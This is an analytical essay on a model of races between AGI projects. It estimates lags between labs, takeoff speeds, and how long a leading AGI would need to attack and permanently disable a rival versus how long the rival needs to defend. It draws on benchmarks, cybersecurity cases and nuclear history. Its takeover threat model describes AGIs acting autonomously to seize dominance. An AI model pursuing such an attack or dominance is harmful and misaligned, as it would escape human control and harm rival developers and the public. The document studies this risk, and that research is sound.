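The 18 months is an input to this comparison. Gan takes it and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, assumes the 50% share, and adjusts the importance of the prize until racing labs choose that share. Gan calls the inputs illustrative. With a catastrophe probability of 25% at full speed, the best common share is 0.72%, which gives a takeoff of about 48 months by the formula above. If a full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no value for the importance of the prize makes labs settle on 50%. The lowest median in the October forecasts was nine months, so this case is worth worrying about. When Gan keeps the importance of the prize fixed instead, labs facing a nine-month takeoff put 95% of their computing power into research and finish in seven months.

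A rule that all labs follow need not change who wins an LAD race, since it lengthens every takeoff equally. But it would be very sensitive to cheating. By the same formula, a lab that secretly spent 1% of its computing power on research instead of 0.06% would finish in about 46 months, almost two years before the others. A lab would also fall behind if it openly adopted the 0.06% share alone. Gan finds that its two rivals would cut their shares only to 35%. They would then finish in about 20 months, four years before it.

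The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit speed, so Gan expects it to leave the pace unchanged. Complete openness would have a larger effect. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so they would lose a reason to hurry, and in the model all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule.

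### The last three months

In Gan's full-speed takeoff, capability takes about 15 months to reach the halfway point of the index and covers the other half in the last three months. How much a one-month lag matters therefore depends heavily on the stage of the takeoff. The table applies Gan's formula to a follower that repeats the leader's path one month later.

| Months since the leader's takeoff began | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Gap |
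|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10% | 8% | 2 points |
| 12 | 29% | 25% | 4 points |
| 15 | 49% | 41% | 8 points |
| 18 | 100% | 75% | 25 points |

The LAD model treats all four rows alike, because the lag is always a month. If the outcome depends on capability, an attack in month 18 should have a much better chance of succeeding than an attack in month 6.

The safety value of a month's delay also varies. Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger lies in the second half of the index. At full speed, an average month among the last three is then about 15 times as dangerous as an average month before them. Even so, a pause in Gan's model does more good early than near the end, because safety research continues during the pause and reduces all the danger still to come. The lab also spends an early pause with a weaker and less dangerous system.

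Gan's formula for a pause at the start of takeoff also works for pauses that begin later. A one-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%, and one at the halfway point lowers it to about 74%. A pause that begins with one month of takeoff left raises it to about 78%. This last result depends on the assumption that the danger ends when takeoff does. If a TED-AI remained dangerous afterwards, a late month of safety research would also reduce the danger after takeoff, so a late pause would look better.

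## Measure the lag between projects

The lag in the LAD model separates two AGIs that do not exist yet, so nobody can observe it. People can only measure how far apart today's projects are, and several ways of doing so give different numbers.

### Gap, lag and catch-up time

*Agreements Have a Clock*, another of Gan's papers, distinguishes three measures. The capability gap is the difference between two projects' scores at one moment. The calendar lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. The catch-up time is how long the follower would take to reach the leader's current level.

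Suppose the leader scores 50 on some scale in July and 70 in December, and the follower reaches 50 in December. The gap is 20 points and the calendar lag is five months. If the leader then stopped and the follower gained 2 points a month, the catch-up time would be ten months. The table starts from this case and changes one thing at a time.

| | Capability gap | Calendar lag | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
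| December | 20 points | 5 months | 10 months |
| The leader suddenly jumps to 90 | 40 points | 5 months | 20 months |
| The follower doubles its speed instead | 20 points | 5 months | 5 months |

The jump doubles the gap but does not affect the calendar lag, because the leader still passed 50 in July. The follower's speed affects only the catch-up time.

Lag time in the LAD model is a calendar lag, measured at the level where an AGI first exists. Today's calendar lag is a good estimate of it only if the lag stays about the same until an AGI exists. Catch-up time is more useful for working out how long a leader could safely pause.

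### How long a paused leader stays ahead

Gan's formula for catch-up time assumes that a follower advances in two ways. Its own research closes a fixed number of points each month. Diffusion, which is whatever it gains from the leader's ideas, products and leaks, closes a fixed share of the remaining gap. Call the first a, the second δ and the gap G. Once the leader halts, the gap shrinks at the rate

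a + δG

Now add the constant a/δ to the gap. The sum G + a/δ shrinks at the rate δ(G + a/δ), which is always the same share of itself, so it decays exponentially. If the gap was G₀ when the leader halted, then after t months

G + a/δ = (G₀ + a/δ) · e^(−δt)

The follower has caught up when G is zero. Setting G to zero and solving for t gives the catch-up time T*:

T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀/a

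The ratio u is the follower's rate of progress from diffusion divided by its rate of progress from its own research, both measured at the moment of the halt. If u is 4, the follower was getting four points from the leader for every point it produced itself.

To use the formula, one has to know u, which nobody has measured. Gan infers it from two other numbers. A follower that was keeping pace before the halt was moving at a + δG₀ points a month, so its calendar lag was G₀/(a + δG₀). Dividing the catch-up time by this lag leaves an expression that contains only u:

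T* / lag = (1 + u) · ln(1 + u) / u

The two numbers come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which estimates that China is about four to eight months behind the United States but would need about a year to catch up if the US halted. With a lag of 6 months and a catch-up time of 12 months, the ratio is 2 and u is about 3.9. Diffusion then supplies 3.9/4.9, or 80%, of the follower's progress and closes about 13% of the gap each month.

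The next table shows how this case develops, on a scale where both projects were gaining one point a month and the follower was six points behind.

| Months since the halt | Remaining gap | Monthly gain from own research | Monthly gain from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

In the first six months the follower covers more than two thirds of the distance. The rest takes another six months because the follower has less and less left to copy.

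The inferred share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion is very sensitive to the lag. With the same 12-month catch-up time, the share is 94% for a lag of four months and 58% for a lag of eight months. The lag and the catch-up time are both judgements, so I would treat the 80% as a consequence of the AI Futures Project's views, not as evidence for them. Gan's fuller model, in which research speeds up over time, gives a similar share of 81%.

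In the example, the follower can never overtake a leader that slows down but keeps moving at 0.2 points a month or more, because once the follower has nearly caught up, it has only its own research to rely on. Slowing down still shrinks the leader's margin. If the leader continues at half speed, the gap settles at about 2.2 points, and the time the leader could stop before being caught falls from 12 months towards 6.8.

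### Why independent followers catch up sooner

Two followers that are both six months behind can have very different catch-up times. Gan compares followers that start with the same lag and the same speed but get different shares of their progress from diffusion. When the share falls from 81% to 41%, the catch-up time falls from 12 months to 7.6. A follower that keeps pace entirely through its own research needs 6 months, and one that also has as much computing power as the leader needs 4.4.

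This is because the follower's own research does not slow as the gap closes. In Gan's fuller model, that research grows with computing power, and this growth also shortens catch-up time during a long pause. A follower that relies on diffusion looks faster than it is while the leader is still advancing.

Chinese developers probably rely heavily on diffusion at present, because they have much less computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. One channel is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026 three US security agencies said that Chinese developers had aggressively distilled American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Ordinary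 leaks matter too. The AI Futures Project, defending its earlier forecast that China would stay three to six months behind through 2028, pointed out that a rival can learn a lot by talking to a model, reading the papers about it, or hiring the people who built it.

This dependence is a problem for the LAD model because a leader whose AGI is planning an attack will probably not publish its methods or sell access to the system. If diffusion stopped in the example above, the follower would gain only its own 0.2 points a month and would need almost 30 months to cover six points. A six-month lag between public models could therefore become much longer at the point where the LAD model uses it. Theft of the finished system would shorten the lag instead.

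### What the benchmarks say about China and open models

The best-known estimates of calendar lag come from Epoch AI, which combines the results of many standard tests (benchmarks) into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch found the last date on which the best US model had scored no higher than that day's best Chinese model, counting scores within one point of each other as equal. The lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed OpenAI's GPT-4 from March 2023.

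A second estimate compares open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published so that anyone can run them, with closed models. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open and the leading US models are closed, so this is almost the same as comparing Chinese models with US ones. Epoch AI found that open models lagged by an average of four months from January to May 2026. It counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed model unless the closed model was better by a statistically significant margin. If it had required the open model to score higher, the lag would have been six months.

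CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (unrelated to the Center for AI Safety), estimated a longer lag, of about eight months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro. In spring 2026 it tested the model, then the most capable Chinese one it had evaluated, on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, the result placed V4 Pro close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, while DeepSeek itself considered V4 Pro roughly equal to much newer US models.

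The choice of tests probably explains part of the difference. Two of CAISI's nine benchmarks used tasks that developers could not have trained on. Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder at the public ones. It adds that its figure may therefore be too low.

| Source | Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, range 4–14 |
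| Epoch AI | Open and closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models | Spring 2026 | About 8 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | Chinese open models and closed models | Summer 2026 | 4–7 months |
| AI Futures Project | China and the US | Summer 2026 | 4–8 months |

The British figure is from NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, which adds that the lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025. So the UK institute sees the lag shrinking, while CAISI saw it growing. The Decoder notes that an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis showed it roughly constant. The sources agree much more on how long the lag is than on how it is changing, and the AI Futures Project's range of four to eight months covers most of their estimates of its length.

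In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of front-end coding. US policymakers had been counting on a lead of six to 12 months, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Moonshot's own results were more mixed. Of the 35 benchmarks it published, Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). The Korea Times reported that by mid-September newer models had pushed Kimi K3 from third to ninth place in Artificial Analysis's ranking. In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, and that their developers were under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

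All these numbers compare countries or types of model, but the LAD model needs the lag between the leader and the next project, which may be another American company. On Epoch AI's scores, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, from April 2026, was half a point below a model Google had released eight weeks earlier, a difference well within the margin of error. Someone who enters a six-month lag for China may be leaving out a rival only weeks behind.

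### A small gap can be a long lag

*China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, October 2026) put the performance gap between the best Chinese and US models at around 3%, the lowest on record. Converting that gap into months requires knowing how quickly the leader's score was rising. If the leader took six months to gain its last 3%, the lag is six months.

Many benchmarks also have a ceiling. Once two models answer 90% of the questions correctly, the better one can't score much higher than the other. For example, takoekino.pro's *Правительство США утверждает, что лучшие китайские ИИ-модели отстают от американских* (2026), a Russian-language report on the CAISI evaluation, lists scores of 90% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 91% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on a test of graduate-level science. On a harder cybersecurity test, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved about 32% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 71%.

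CAISI tries to avoid this problem with a statistical method from exam scoring, which estimates a model's ability based on the tasks it solves and how hard they are. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point difference means ten times the odds of solving a task. The same Russian report gives GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260 and DeepSeek about 800, so GPT-5.5 had roughly 14 times DeepSeek's odds of solving a task, even though the two countries' models were almost equal on some of the best-known tests.

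Even on a good scale, the gap in points and the lag in months can change by different amounts. Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 with 151.6 points on Epoch AI's index, when OpenAI's best model had 157.7. Three days later OpenAI released a model with 159.4, so the gap grew from 6.1 points to 7.8. The calendar lag grew by only three days, because the date on which closed models had passed 151.6 had not changed.

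A single lag also hides differences between skills. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 was far behind on offensive cyber tasks in the same month that it led a coding ranking. The cyber result is probably more relevant to an LAD race, but it is less certain because CAISI estimated the model's cyber ability from one benchmark with 41 tasks.

### Earlier technology races

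Bostrom's range for past technological races, a few months to a few years, is wide enough to include every estimate above. The best-known cases span most of that range. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, 49 months after the United States. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, and the United States followed less than four months later.

These lags depend on what counts as reaching the goal. The Soviet Union put the first person in space in April 1961. An American made a short flight into space 23 days later, but no American orbited the Earth until February 1962. The lag is three weeks if the goal is reaching space and ten months if it is orbiting the Earth. The problem is worse for AI because AGI, unlike an orbit, has no agreed definition.

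### Models that nobody outside has seen

Every benchmark estimate relies on models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI acknowledges that leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models, for reasons of safety, profit or competition, so the true gap may be larger than estimated.

The size of the error depends on how long each side waits. Suppose the leader reaches some level in January and releases the model in July, while the follower reaches the same level in October and releases its model in November. The releases are four months apart, but the projects are nine months apart. In general,

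true lag = observed lag + leader's release delay − follower's release delay

If both projects wait equally long before releasing their models, the lag between their public releases matches the true lag. A follower that keeps its models in-house for longer than the leader does is closer than it looks. Outsiders rarely know either delay. If the leader stops releasing its best models altogether, the public lag becomes almost useless as a measure of the true one.

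Hidden progress also changes what the competitors do. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms that each choose a development speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (the maximum). Safety advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any time while either firm's capability is ahead of safety, but not otherwise. Its likelihood stays the same or rises as the firm gets further ahead. A firm earns more when its own capability rises and less when its rival's does.

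The firms can agree to pace, which means that both develop exactly as fast as safety does. Each threatens to race forever if it catches the other racing. If both see everything immediately, a cheat gains no head start. But suppose a model stays internal for a time L before its developer deploys it, and only then becomes visible, earns money and creates risk. A firm can now race for the whole of L while its rival still paces. By the time the rival notices, the cheat is ahead by

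L · (1 − g)

The rival then races too, but both are now at top speed, so the lead never closes. If the deployment lag L is a year and safe development proceeds at half the maximum speed, the cheat gains the equivalent of six months' full-speed development. Once L exceeds some critical length, this permanent lead is worth breaking the agreement for.

The lag matters only when the danger is moderate. If the danger is low enough, a firm gains more by racing than by pacing even when nothing is hidden, so no agreement lasts. If the danger is high enough, a firm prefers to pace, however well it could hide its racing.

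An example with invented numbers illustrates the range in between. Suppose safety advances at half speed, firms discount future profits at 30% a year, and the danger is constant whenever a firm is ahead of safety. A year of full-speed development raises a firm's own profits by about 20% and lowers its rival's by about 10%. Under Fudenberg and Koh's conditions, pacing is then impossible if the risk of disaster is below 5% a year and possible with any deployment lag if the risk is 10% or more. At 6%, pacing is possible only if the lag is shorter than about ten and a half months, and at 8%, the lag can be up to three and a half years.

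Two assumptions probably make hiding look more attractive than it is. One is that a model creates no risk until its developer deploys it, although a dangerous system could also do harm from inside the company. The other is that nothing leaks. If diffusion closed 13% of the gap each month, as in the example from Gan, and both firms raced at the same speed, the cheat would lose half its lead in about five months. But a hidden model is harder to copy, so diffusion might be slow when it would be most useful.

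Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by letting an outside evaluator such as METR follow their research. This would shorten how long a firm can race unseen. It would also give modellers the dates on which projects reached each level internally, which estimates of lag time should use.

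## Estimate attack time and defence time

No AGI has attacked another, so there is no record of how long an attack or a defence takes. We can instead split each task into stages, find out how long people need for each one, and estimate how much faster an AI system could be. Cybersecurity is the best place to start because Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect AGIs to fight partly by hacking, and human attackers and defenders have left evidence of when they carried out many of the stages.

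### Add up the stages

The numbers in this table are invented. They are based on the assumption that AI does purely digital work 20 times as fast as people and speeds up nothing else.

| Task | Stage | People alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Find weaknesses | 40 days | 2 days |
| Attack | Prepare and test a method | 40 days | 2 days |
| Attack | Wait for an opportunity | 10 days | 10 days |
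| Attack | Take control of the rival's hardware | 30 days | 30 days |
| **Attack** | **Total** | **120 days** | **44 days** |
| Defence | Find weaknesses | 20 days | 1 day |
| Defence | Write and test repairs | 20 days | 1 day |
| Defence | Get approval | 10 days | 10 days |
| Defence | Install the repairs everywhere | 20 days | 20 days |
| **Defence** | **Total** | **70 days** | **32 days** |

The attack becomes less than three times as fast, although AI does two of its four stages 20 times as fast. In general, if a task takes time T and AI speeds up a share f of it by a factor s, the new duration is

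T · (1 − f + f/s)

However large s becomes, the task still takes at least T · (1 − f), which is 40 days for this attack. Andrew Lohn, a security researcher at Georgetown University, likewise argues in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) that one slow part keeps a real campaign slow, because the stages often depend on one another and some recur. When stages can run side by side, only the longest adds to the total.

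AI changes the winner in this example. When people do the work, a follower 30 days behind survives with 20 days to spare, because the attack takes 120 days and the follower's lag and defence together take 100 (30 + 70). With AI, the follower loses by 18 days, because the attack gets 76 days shorter and the defence only 38.

Some stages can also start before takeoff ends, and attack time and defence time include only the work still left at that point. Lohn thinks slow preparation helps explain why states set up access to each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime. The follower's human engineers could likewise get approval and install general protections before its AGI exists. If only the example's two days of digital work remained, the follower would survive with 12 days to spare.

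### Finding flaws before a rival does

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make a provisional case that defence will probably take longer than attack. They base it on a model by Garfinkel and Dafoe, in which two sides search the defender's software for flaws. Suppose there are N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender finds and repairs D. A flaw found by the attacker has a chance of (N − D)/N of having escaped the defender, so the attacker can expect to have

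A · (N − D) / N

usable flaws. The next table applies this to software with ten flaws and two sides that search equally hard.

| Flaws each side finds | Usable flaws the attacker can expect |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

When each side finds only one flaw, they have probably found different ones, so the defender's work was almost useless. More searching by both sides helps the attacker at first. Once each has found half the flaws, further searching helps the defender, because it reduces the number of flaws that only the attacker knows about. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where a small army leaves gaps in its line and a large one can cover the whole border.

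The balance may shift toward the defender long before the defender is safe. An attacker may need only one flaw, and if the software has 1,000, the attacker can expect to have more than one that the defender hasn't found, until each side has found 999.

The model also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are independent. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that highly optimised tools might lead both sides to find more of the same flaws, which would favour the defender. But in an LAD race, the leader's system may be better at searching than the follower's. It could then find everything the follower finds and more, so the overlap would not protect the follower.

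To use any of this in the LAD model, we have to convert investment into time. Investment should shorten both attack time (AT) and defence time (DT), and it favours offence when it shortens AT faster than DT. The draft has investment increasing DT, which is presumably a slip. It also infers that DT is then greater than AT, but this doesn't follow. Suppose an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 10, and doubling everyone's investment cuts these to 20 days and 9. Offence has gained, but DT is still shorter than AT. The change can still matter, because a follower 15 days behind would have survived by 5 days before the extra investment and loses by 4 days after it.

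In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a flaw also becomes harmless as soon as the defender finds it. In practice, someone has to write a patch and install it on every machine, which can take much longer than finding the flaw.

### Many weak layers

A defender can also rely on several imperfect layers of defence. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) models two ways of doing this. In the first, an attack fails if any one layer holds. If each layer fails with probability p, an attack gets through all n layers with probability pⁿ. Ten layers that each fail 43% of the time would let through about one attack in 4,600. If the number of attacks grew a millionfold, the defender would need 17 more such layers to keep the risk from rising.

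In the second, no layer has to hold. Each one delays the attacker for a time τ, and meanwhile the defender detects intruders at a rate λ. The chance of getting past one layer unnoticed is e^(−λτ), and if N attackers try independently, the chance that at least one gets past all n layers is

1 − (1 − e^(−λτn))^N

Lohn defines the defensive speed advantage, λτ, as the time an attacker needs for one layer divided by the average time the defender needs to notice an intruder. If both times are ten hours, λτ is 1. The table shows how the risk changes with λτ.

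| Case | λτ | Layers | Attacks | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 10 | 100 | 0.5% |
| Twice as many attacks | 1 | 10 | 200 | 0.9% |
| Attackers twice as fast | 0.5 | 10 | 100 | 49% |
| Attackers twice as fast, twice as many layers | 0.5 | 20 | 100 | 0.5% |

Doubling the number of attacks roughly doubles the risk, but doubling the attackers' speed raises it far more because they gain at every layer and the gains multiply. Doubling the speed raises a single attack's chance of success from about 1 in 22,000 to 1 in 148. At the original speed, the attackers would need about 148 times as many attempts to create the same risk.

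This result depends on having many layers of defence. With one layer, adding a second attack raises the risk from 37% to 60%, and doubling the attackers' speed instead raises it to 61%. Lohn points out that public web services may have few layers of defence.

The attacks also have to be independent, and at present they mostly aren't, since a thousand copies of the same malicious program tend to fail for the same reason. AI could make each attempt different, or let attackers learn from their failures. In another version of the model, each attacker keeps its progress until the defender catches it. Lohn considers 100,000 such attackers against 15 layers, each of which takes about 20 attempts to break, with a 5% chance of detection at each attempt. The chance of even one breach is below 5%, and doubling the layers reduces it to about one in a hundred million.

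In the LAD model a defence gives no protection until it is finished, but a defender with nine of these ten layers is already fairly safe, because one attack in about 8,100 would succeed at the starting speeds. For a defence of this kind, DT should therefore be the time needed to reach an acceptable risk, which may be much shorter than the time needed to install every planned layer.

The models also differ on what happens when attack and defence speed up equally. In Lohn's model, λτ stays the same, and the only harm comes from the extra attempts that fast attackers can fit in. In the LAD model, the speed-up helps the leader because the lag stays the same. In the race with an attack time of 30 days, a defence time of 3 days and a lag of 15 days, the follower survives by 12 days. If AI halves both the attack time and the defence time, the leader wins by a day and a half. Lohn similarly concludes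 that, for states, an attack that takes days or weeks instead of months improves the attacker's position even if defence has sped up more, because the victim gets less warning.

### Which stages AI can speed up

Lohn doubts that AI will speed up everything. Computers already scan networks automatically. Files can't move faster than the network allows, a disk encrypts at the same speed whether a person or an AI gives the command, and a deceptive email does nothing until someone reads it. Attackers often go slowly to avoid detection. Defenders can also add delays, for instance by requiring a person to approve risky actions.

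The stages with the most room for improvement require skilled thought. Lohn lists finding flaws, working out how unfamiliar software functions, and writing repairs. Attackers and defenders both do such work, but defenders have more to do afterwards. They can't restart important systems whenever they like, and a faulty update can do as much harm as an attack. In 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded airlines. Managers may also have to approve each change. Lohn argues that faster technology helps attackers more than defenders when approval is the slowest stage.

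### The PHP flaws of October 2026

A 2026 race between attackers and repairers shows how long several of these stages now take. Two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs on about 70% of websites, could let a stranger take over a server. @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026) gives the fullest account of the repair. A developer on the PHP project noticed signs of one flaw in 2024, but nobody had yet shown how to exploit it. The project's developers considered several repairs, each with drawbacks, and could not agree on one.

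| Date in 2026 | Days from the fix | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July | −83 | The security company Calif begins an audit of PHP |
| 11 August | −71 | Calif reports a way to take over a server |
| 17 October | −4 | Amazon's decoy servers record an attempted attack |
| 20 October | −1 | Word of the flaws leaks |
| 21 October | 0 | The PHP project releases the fix, a day earlier than planned |
| 26 October | 5 | By this date, researchers have confirmed successful attacks |
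| 19 November | 29 | More than half the exposed servers still lack the fix |

Calif took 12 days to find a working attack. Its researchers had help from an AI model, though a person decided where to look, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. OpenAI reported the same underlying cause on the same day as Calif. Such overlap would favour defenders in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, but we can't tell from one coincidence how common it is.

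The repair then took 71 days, even though the project gave it top priority. AI tools helped to check reports and reproduce attacks, but a person made every decision and worked on every patch, according to ABC Color's *Desarrollador PHP urge usar parches para corregir vulnerabilidades críticas en servidores* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) counts one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors at the PHP Foundation, which funds the language's development. AI had also added to their work. From July on, @IT reports, the project dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. By speeding up some stages, AI had therefore created a queue at a slower one.

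Attacks began before the official release. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* reports that it is unclear how the first of the attackers, on 17 October, knew about the flaws. The internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the fix came out, hundreds of thousands in the two hours after, and later millions.

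Successful attacks came more slowly. Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí* reports confirmed attacks only on a researcher's decoys. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on* cites another security firm's report of 26 October that intruders had taken over 24 firewalls.

Installation was the slowest stage for many owners. On 19 November, more than half of the over 50 million exposed servers were still open to attack, according to Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that 73% of PHP installations were running versions the project no longer supported at the time of the disclosure. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which is about organisations that are slow to defend themselves in this way, warns that AI could remove the shortage of skilled labour that has so far limited the number of attacks.

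About three weeks after the release, ITPro reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins, though it acknowledged that others might still come to light. The LAD rule would have predicted disaster for a typical unrepaired server, because attackers succeeded within five days of the fix and the owner needed more than 29 days to install it.

This is largely because one successful attack does not mean the attack works generally. An attack built for one server rarely works on the next without adjustment, so each new target adds time. In Hacktron's test, frontier models made the adjustment in hours, while the open models it tried failed. Attack time therefore depends heavily on which model the attacker has, and an estimate from October 2026 could soon be out of date.

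Some owners, including the Metropolitan Police in London and several Dutch government services, also took their websites offline, which was faster than repairing them. An AGI could similarly disconnect itself while it prepared a full defence, although losing network access would slow its other work too.

The interval between repair and attack varied widely for other flaws from the same period. The dates below come from Hacktron. Some are the days when CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added a flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known to use, so the attacks may have begun earlier.

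| Software | Fix available | First dated sign of attack | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHP | 21 October | Attempt on 17 October | 4 days before the fix |
| Brotli (data compression) | 21 October | CISA listing on 27 October | At most 6 days |
| GitLab (code hosting), first flaw | 12 October | Attack on 20–21 October | At most 8–9 days |
| Plex (media server) | Early August | CISA listing on 20 October | At most about 11 weeks |
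| GitLab, second flaw | 21 October | None reported two weeks later | Unknown |

These were among the most serious incidents of the month, so they probably make attackers look faster than they usually are. Repairs also don't come to an end. On 19 November the PHP project fixed 18 more flaws, seven of them critical, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026). A security firm had used AI models to find one of the critical flaws. Permanent defence in the LAD model would require the defender to have found almost every flaw, which the PHP project clearly hasn't done yet.

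How much of this applies to AGIs depends on who controls the machines. In the PHP case, millions of server owners had to act separately, and many hadn't updated for years. An AGI that ran its own data centre could install a repair in hours, so 29 days would be far too long an estimate of its defence time. If it needed a cloud company's permission, some of the human delays would remain. The estimate of attack time may be too short, because breaking into a server is much easier than permanently disabling a rival that keeps backups and fights back.

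### The American nuclear monopoly

An attack whose effects must be permanent may need physical power as well as hacking. The United States had a 49-month lead in atomic weapons but did not achieve dominance, either because an adequate attack would have taken longer than the lead or because the country had other reasons not to attack.

Declassified US government figures support the first explanation for most of the period.

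| Year | US nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |
| 1950 | 299 |

Thirteen bombs of the size used on Japan would not have disabled the Soviet Union, which had just survived the loss of more than 20 million people. In May 1949 a US military committee assessed a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It expected the attack to destroy 30–40% of Soviet industrial capacity but not to make the country surrender. The United States had needed almost its whole nuclear lead to build enough bombs for this plan.

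This doesn't give us a minimum attack time, because the United States wasn't hurrying. It had sent most of its wartime army home. In 1948 the CIA thought the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb was mid-1953, four years after the actual test, and a leader that overestimates its lead has less reason to rush.

Other restraints became more important after 1949. A single nuclear test did not give the Soviet Union a defence in the LAD sense, since it still had to build weapons and the means to deliver them. By 1952 the United States had more than 800 weapons and the Soviet Union only a few dozen, but the United States still did not attack. The Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response. NSC-68, a policy paper written for President Truman in 1950, rejected a preventive war, partly because many Americans would find it repugnant and partly because it might not force a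 surrender.

A shortage of weapons therefore explains American restraint well in 1946 but less well in 1952. Attributing the whole period of restraint to attack time would lead us to overestimate the attack time of an AGI with no allies to protect and no moral objections.

The comparison with the US stockpile is most relevant to the physical stages of an AI attack. The digital stages would probably be short, because copying software takes almost no time, whereas the United States had to manufacture every bomb. But a rival project might restore its system from a backup, and a government might protect its data centres with soldiers. If the leader had to overcome these defences, its attack time would include building or acquiring physical forces, which the stockpile figures show can take years even for the richest country in the world.

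## Convert network access, capability and resources into time

The LAD model measures everything in time, so bombs, chips and network connections matter only if they lengthen or shorten a lag, an attack or a defence. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's two examples, an AGI without internet access is slower at both attack and defence, and an AGI that is already superintelligent when its takeoff ends is faster at both.

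Measuring very different advantages in time makes them comparable. For example, if 10,000 chips and a network connection would each shorten an attack by four days, they count equally in the model. The draft mostly gives only the direction of each effect, so the user has to estimate its size. The table adds several factors that the draft does not discuss.

| Factor | Effect on the durations | Reason | Evidence |
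|---|---|---|---|
| No network access | AT and DT longer | The AGI can't reach its rival or get outside help | Argument only |
| High capability at release | AT and DT shorter | Planning and technical work go faster | Argument, some support from cybersecurity |
| More computing power for the leader | LT longer, leader's AT shorter | Faster research before AGI, more copies of the AGI afterwards | Forecasts and models |
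| Scarce materials or energy | AT and DT longer, perhaps LT too | Physical work has to wait for supplies | Argument, historical analogy |
| More projects | LT shorter, AT longer | Smaller gaps between projects, more rivals to defeat | Argument only |
| Sudden jumps in capability | LT longer | One project may jump long before the next | Argument only |
| Theft of the leader's model weights | LT shorter | The thief skips most of the development | Scenario forecast |
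| Openness by the leader | LT probably shorter | Rivals can build on the leader's work | Game theory, policy analysis |
| Headwind for the leader | LT shorter | Secrets leak and large organisations are inefficient | Argument, some support from today's AI industry |

### Network access and capability at release

Where to count the delay from a missing network connection depends on whether the AGI can already act on its own goals. If the developer's security stops it from doing so at all, its takeoff has not ended, and the delay belongs in TT. If it already acts autonomously but only inside a closed network, the delay belongs in AT and DT. Counting the same isolation in both places would make the AGI look much slower than it is.

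Capability at release also affects takeoff time, because a system usually becomes more capable by spending longer in development. In the race with an attack time of 30 days, a defence time of 3 days and a lag of 15 days, the follower survives by 12 days. Suppose the leader stays in takeoff for ten more days and can then attack in 7 days instead of 30. The delay reduces its lead by ten days but shortens its attack by 23, so the leader now wins by one day.

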